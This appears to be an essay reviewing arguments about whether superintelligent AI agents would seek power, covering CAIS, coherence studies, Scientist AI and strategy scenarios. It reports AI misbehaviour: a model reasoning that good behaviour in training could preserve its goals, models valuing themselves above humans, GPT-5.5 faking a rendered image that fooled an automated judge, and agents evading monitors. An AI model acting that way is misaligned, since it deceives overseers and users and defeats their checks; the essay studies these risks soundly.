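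Katzke holds that the orthogonality thesis entails normative antirealism, the view that there are no truths about what to value that reason could discover. If there were such truths, he argues, a superintelligent agent would find them and adopt better goals. Bostrom had already explained why a moral realist can accept the thesis. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a system could have all of that without the ability to grasp moral truths. His example, borrowed from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

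Katzke's main reply to Gallow, which doesn't depend on metaethics, is that the goals of real AI systems will not be random. People will build agents to pursue the kinds of things they want, and will probably train them on data full of human goals. Power helps with many of those goals, which is why people value money and status. Gallow's examples of goals that don't favour power are not typical of humans. In one, Sia's only goal is to die. In another, she only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Katzke adds that AI development might involve pressures like those that gave humans their goals, but he leaves it to empirical work to determine whether power would be useful for the goals superintelligent agents are likely to have.

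People do, however, build machines for particular jobs, such as delivering milk. Gallow suggests that if developers train Sia for a task, she is more likely to want to perform it than to want any of the countless alternatives. Drexler went further and held that practically all useful tasks have natural limits in scope and time. If training produces the intended goals and those goals are bounded, human purposes could make power less useful to AI agents. Katzke replies that such limits are hard to specify. For example, a system whose goal is to deliver milk in as few ticks of someone's watch as possible might start by destroying the watch.

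Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand people so crudely. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently over a long task, but it counts against assuming that a superintelligence would take every instruction absurdly literally.

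An AI system that learned human goals from its training data might learn human scruples as well as ambition. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, nearly everyone could use more power, but few people devote their lives to getting it. Katzke's argument gives good reason to expect that power would be useful to AI agents, but much less reason to expect that they would pursue it regardless of what else they had to sacrifice.

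### Clean and messy agents

An agent might not seek power even if doing so were rational. It may lack the necessary beliefs, like a chess program that could win more games by manipulating its human opponent but has no beliefs about people. Its goals may also be too disorganised. Carlsmith contrasts a "clean" mind, which has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing it, with a "messy" one, whose apparent goals emerge from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. Katzke argues that a messy system could be superhuman at everything its heuristics cover and still never take power-seeking options outside that range.

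This argument fits poorly with his assumption that the system outperforms people at every important task. Those tasks include military and political strategy, so the system's heuristics would cover gaining power. The system might still never use its strategic skill for purposes of its own, but that is a narrower hope than the argument offers. Messiness also doesn't guarantee safety, since humans are messy agents and some of them have seized countries.

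Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function, a single scale of value, could describe language models' preferences. This requires the preferences to be consistent, so that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They sampled each model's preferences independently and found high coherence, which increased with scale. The models sometimes had values that developers would not want, such as valuing themselves above humans.

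*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) concerns mistakes instead of preferences, and splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A kitchen scale that always reads 2 grams too high has a mean squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A scale that reads 2 grams too high half the time and 2 grams too low the rest has the same error, all of it from variance. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be like the first scale, while failures like those of the second would look more like industrial accidents. In a synthetic test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

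The two findings are compatible, because a model can have consistent preferences and still be erratic at carrying out tasks. A model can also become more reliable while variance makes up a growing share of its error. If bias² fell from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, variance's share would rise from 50% to 67%, but the total error would fall by more than half. The measure also counts rare behaviour as incoherent. If a model made a carefully planned attempt to take power in one run out of 100 and behaved well in the others, variance would make up 99% of its error.

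The safety lab Apollo Research has more direct evidence about an agent's reasons to preserve its goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. They noticed this in transcripts of standard tests that didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to elicit it. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training didn't change those goals, and then pursue them after release.

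GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, so this was not an attempt to gain power against their wishes. The model also may not have worked out the value of protecting its goals in the way Bostrom's argument supposes. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. Still, their report makes it harder to count on messy systems to overlook everything outside their immediate task.

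### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad argues that the leading arguments about AI don't show that agents would try to rule the world. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks world domination. Showing that a system is misaligned isn't enough, because even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To be catastrophic, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

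Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a well-known mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that if one option leaves an agent with a wider range of future states than another, it will be the better option under most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among those states. Shutdown leaves only one state, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. But if sophisticated agents would stay out because they see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

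His deeper objection is that we can infer little about which goals an agent is likely to have from the number of possible goals. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that preference isn't just luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime.

Tarsney and Thorstad agree that power is useful for many goals, and neither claims that real AI systems will have random goals. They disagree about how to respond to the remaining uncertainty. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk, and he thinks it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to train out a default tendency to seek power. But he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent had such a tendency would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad thinks a danger that already gets so much attention from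 governments needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that nobody has supplied one.

They also have different situations in mind. Tarsney's results predict most about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. An agent with many strong rivals might reasonably prefer not to compete for power. Katzke's superintelligence would succeed if it tried to take power, so Tarsney's results apply best to agents like it. Thorstad's comparison with ordinary people is less reassuring here, because almost no one has had a realistic chance of ruling the world. He thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing anyway, but that depends on human values, and an AI system would feel the same way only if training had given it similar values.

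## Deciding whether advanced AI will be agentic, and what to do in each case

Arguments about what a superintelligent agent would want only matter if somebody builds one. Gallow wondered why a superintelligence couldn't play chess, write emails, manage someone's money and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things. Katzke finds the question slightly confused. He thinks a system with nothing like a desire isn't an agent, and that even a chess program has a minimal desire to win, in the scores it gives to positions. But a superintelligence might lack a broader desire that covers all its jobs, such as the desire to be a good assistant. It might be a collection of smaller systems, each with one narrow goal.

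### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Drexler developed this idea in his Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model. In one of his examples, a translation service with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would translate better, but the knowledge wouldn't give it goals for what happens after it delivers the text. Drexler thought that stronger optimisation would narrow its focus, because if developers reward the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something else lowers its reward.

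The collection can still be general, because one of the services is developing new services. This gave Drexler an alternative to the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites itself to become smarter. In his version, some services automate AI research and produce better tools, including better research tools, while the finished products stay fixed. A translation system doesn't need to contain an AI laboratory, just as a car doesn't need to contain a car factory. Developers can test a fixed product thoroughly before they release it.

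Katzke accepts that people could build TAI this way, but he denies that this shows they will, or that a collection of services would work as well as an agent. Drexler answered the worry about performance by including a service that coordinates the others behind a single interface, and others that build agents for bounded tasks, so by definition his services can do anything useful that a general agent can. But this doesn't address how efficiently they can do it. Someone or something has to divide a large job into tasks, and details can get lost whenever one service passes its work to another. A single agent that remembers the whole job might finish it sooner and more cheaply.

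Drexler's forecast was closer to Katzke's than this disagreement suggests. He saw little practical value in general, self-modifying agents, but he expected them to arrive "unless actively prevented" because so many people want to build them. He also warned that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. His hope depended mostly on superintelligent services coming first, because people could then use them to help control later agents.

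### The pull towards agents

Katzke suspects that some tasks of great economic or political value will be easier to automate with one unified agent. If automating them first would give a company or country a large lead, it may choose the easier approach even if that is riskier. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe further pressures, including profit, national security and people's tendency to believe what suits them. They argue that competition favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve the problem.

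Drexler expected people to give machines tactical control in markets and on battlefields, where speed can justify it. He saw little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and leave people more time to evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. This seems right as long as people understand the advice well enough to judge it. If they approve everything anyway, a rival can save time by skipping the approval step without losing anything.

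By late 2026, developers had moved a long way towards agents. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. During testing, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

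Part of the rise in the index came from a better test set-up rather than better models. For the tests that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a separate "critic" agent to review its work. A model that succeeds on commissioned projects also may still not be a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

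These results support the view that advanced AI will be agentic by default, at least in the sense that it will plan and carry out long pieces of work. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will have open-ended goals. Each project has a brief and ends when the work is delivered, so an agent could score 100% without wanting anything beyond the current job. Pairing a worker with a critic is also the kind of arrangement Drexler recommended, and his model always allowed for agents with bounded tasks.

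### The point of critical rationality

Katzke adds a pressure that could come from the system itself. Being more rational helps with most goals, so an agent that can examine its own reasoning might decide to improve it. Katzke calls the level of rationality at which this would start the "point of critical rationality". An agent above that point would make itself more rational, which would make it better at seeing the value of further improvement and at achieving it, so it would continue.

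Now suppose that power-seeking starts at another level, P. If P is higher than R, an agent that passes R will eventually reach P without further help from people. R is then the line not to cross, even though an agent just above R doesn't seek power yet and might pass every test for power-seeking. If P is lower than R, the agent becomes dangerous before it starts to improve itself, so the line is P.

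Katzke says that an agent above R also needs the capacity to reflect on its own rationality, an effective way to improve it, and enough technical ability and freedom to do so. For the whole argument to work, at least six conditions have to hold:

1. The agent can recognise flaws in its own reasoning.
2. It considers fixing them worth the cost.
3. It has the technical ability and the freedom to change itself.
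4. The improvements don't run out before P.
5. Greater rationality would lead an agent with its particular goals to seek power.
6. Nobody stops it between R and P.

The first condition and the technical half of the third will probably be met together, since an agent that is good at AI research should be able to study its own mistakes. But an agent can recognise a flaw without fixing it, as the Gemini model did when it wrote that it should measure its blocks again and then didn't.

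The second condition is less certain. Like power, rationality can be useful without being worth pursuing, and Gallow's agent with random desires may even be biased against improving itself. A messy agent might also have to give up some of its conflicting desires to become more consistent, and those desires count against the change.

Whether the agent reaches P depends on how quickly its improvements shrink. In an invented example, P is 30 points above R on some scale of rationality. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points, and the agent never reaches P. If every round adds 10 points, it reaches P in three rounds. Nobody knows which case is more realistic. It is also unclear whether a single scale makes sense, because an agent could make its beliefs much more accurate and still fail to act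 on them.

The fifth condition is the weakest, because P can't depend on rationality alone. A more rational agent is more consistent in pursuing whatever it cares about. If it cares about honesty or people's right to govern themselves, it will be more consistent in respecting those. Agents with different goals could have very different levels of P, and some might have none.

Developers have the most control over an agent's freedom of action and whether anyone intervenes. They can decide whether the agent may alter its own code or training, and they can monitor it for attempts to do so. But a more capable agent might be better at evading these safeguards, so they aren't independent of the other conditions. It would be a mistake to give each condition a separate probability and multiply them.

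It seems unlikely that all six conditions will hold by accident, but developers are already making some of the improvements that, in Katzke's argument, the agent makes to itself. They train their systems to have accurate beliefs and to follow through on long plans, which could take a system past P before it tries to improve itself. R is a reason to be careful about letting agents modify themselves, but staying below R wouldn't be enough.

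### Four scenarios and their strategies

Katzke ends by considering whether transformative AI will be agentic by default and whether superintelligent agents would seek power by default. He suggests a rough strategy for each combination of answers, and presents these strategies as speculation meant to motivate further work.

| | Power-seeking by default | No power-seeking by default |
|---|---|---|
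| Agency by default | Scenario 1: do not build TAI | Scenario 3: treat AIs as collaborators |
| No agency by default | Scenario 2: do not build agents, and prepare defences | Scenario 4: treat AIs as tools |

In scenario 1, agency is important or necessary for doing some tasks at a superhuman level, and existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building transformative AI (TAI). Katzke's advice not to build TAI follows if agency is necessary. If agency is only the easiest design, developers could try to build TAI out of services instead, and Katzke argues that they have some influence over whether their systems become agents.

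In scenario 2, people naturally build TAI as services, but a single superintelligent agent could still cause a catastrophe. Katzke calls this a unilateralist's curse, where many people can each act alone and the least cautious one decides for everybody. For example, if each of 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of building such an agent, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Katzke therefore recommends using superintelligent services to develop defences as quickly as possible.

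In scenario 3, other threats become the top priority. People might also have to treat AI agents as peers, if agency is part of what makes a being's interests matter morally. Agents would still pose some danger, because an owner could tell one to seek power even if it would never do so by itself. In scenario 4, Drexler's model is broadly correct and the main risks come from other sources, such as misuse.

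In June 2024, Convergence Analysis examined strategy in more detail, asking for "theories of victory" that each combine a lasting state of safety with a plausible way to reach it. One candidate is a moratorium on AI beyond some threshold or of particular kinds. This suits scenario 1, and a version that covered only agents would suit scenario 2. Either moratorium would require unprecedented international coordination and tight control of computing power. Another candidate is defensive acceleration, which means developing defensive uses of AI faster than offensive ones. This is close to Katzke's advice for scenario 2, but private companies may have little incentive to do it, and it is hard to predict which uses of a technology will be defensive.

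The third candidate is an "AI Leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce safety on everyone else. In scenario 1, building one from TAI would create the danger it was supposed to prevent, unless its builders found a way to make it non-agentic. Convergence Analysis didn't choose between the three, but suggested that people without a clear favourite might prefer measures that support several of them, such as strengthening the organisations that govern AI.

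Katzke gave no probabilities for the scenarios, but invented ones can illustrate how a planner could use the grid. Suppose the chance of agency by default is 0.8 and the chance of power-seeking by default is 0.3. If the two are independent, the chance of scenario 1 is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. But they may well be connected, because training a system to pursue long-term goals could make it both more agentic and more inclined to seek power. In the last column, the chance of power-seeking by default is therefore set at 0.35 if agency is the default and 0.10 if it isn't, which keeps the overall chance at 0.3.

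| Scenario | If independent | If connected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not build TAI | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 2. Do not build agents, and prepare defences | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3. AIs as collaborators | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 4. AIs as tools | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Scenario 3 is the most likely in both columns, but its strategy is not necessarily the best choice. A planner who welcomed AI agents as collaborators would have about a one in four chance of being in scenario 1, where the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. If people held back in scenario 3, they would go without the benefits of TAI, but they could change their minds later.

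The grid also makes agency and power-seeking yes-or-no, although Katzke insisted that both come in degrees. An agent that quietly acquires some extra computing power but accepts being switched off doesn't clearly fit either column. The rows have a similar problem, because translation services and long-running agents can coexist. A society with both would need defences against some systems while using others as tools.

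### Would less agentic AI be safer?

The most developed recent proposal for advanced AI without agency is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world), and that removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and, as an extra precaution, limits the system's affordances to little more than answering questions.

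A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model comes up with theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It doesn't rely on the single best theory, but averages over all of them:

probability of an answer = the sum, over all theories, of (the probability of the answer if the theory is true × the probability of the theory given the data)

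Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a safety filter for agents that other people build. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and a proposed action has a 0% chance of causing serious harm under one and a 40% chance under the other. Scientist AI should then estimate the chance of harm at 20%. A filter that blocked anything above 5% would stop the action, whereas a system that had settled on the first theory would let it through.

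In principle, every question has one correct probability given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system can't choose an answer for the effects it would have. Even an honest forecast can have effects, since a prediction about an election might influence the result. The researchers suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

Real systems would only approximate these probabilities, and the methods have so far worked only with short theories about particular domains. Unlike the long-term plan, the short-term plan starts from an existing language model, which may already have picked up goals from human text or from reinforcement learning.

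One objection is that people can supply the agency that a Scientist AI lacks. Someone could ask it how to build a biological weapon and then follow the instructions. Another is that a tool can become an agent with a little extra software. A simple program could keep asking the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and report the results back. Bengio and colleagues raise both problems and propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check questions and answers for danger, backed by security measures, laws and international treaties.

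The more serious objection to Katzke's argument is that tools can be converted into agents. A person who follows harmful instructions is still limited by human speed, and other people can try to stop them. The simple program removes the person, so a design that was safe because it lacked goals and the means to act now has both. Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

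A guardrail also has to understand what it is checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and set its threshold to match human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.25%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which an evaluator could notice only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. A Scientist AI is a different kind of system, but it would need someone else to open the file because it can do very little except answer questions.

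Making a system less agentic lowers the risk that that system will try to gain power. How much it lowers the overall risk depends on whether developers adopt the design, whether they can prevent others from adding the missing parts, and whether tools help more with defence than with building agents. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits for other systems if people can get many of the benefits of AI from safer ones. That would weaken the competitive pressure Katzke describes, but only if the safer systems are nearly as useful.

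Even if all of this went well, the world would end up in Katzke's fourth scenario, where misuse remains. Drexler expected advanced services to help people who want to do harm and to produce addictive products that their victims welcome. A Scientist AI could write propaganda for a government that wants to suppress its opponents, and a guardrail wouldn't prevent this if that government controlled the system and could switch the guardrail off.
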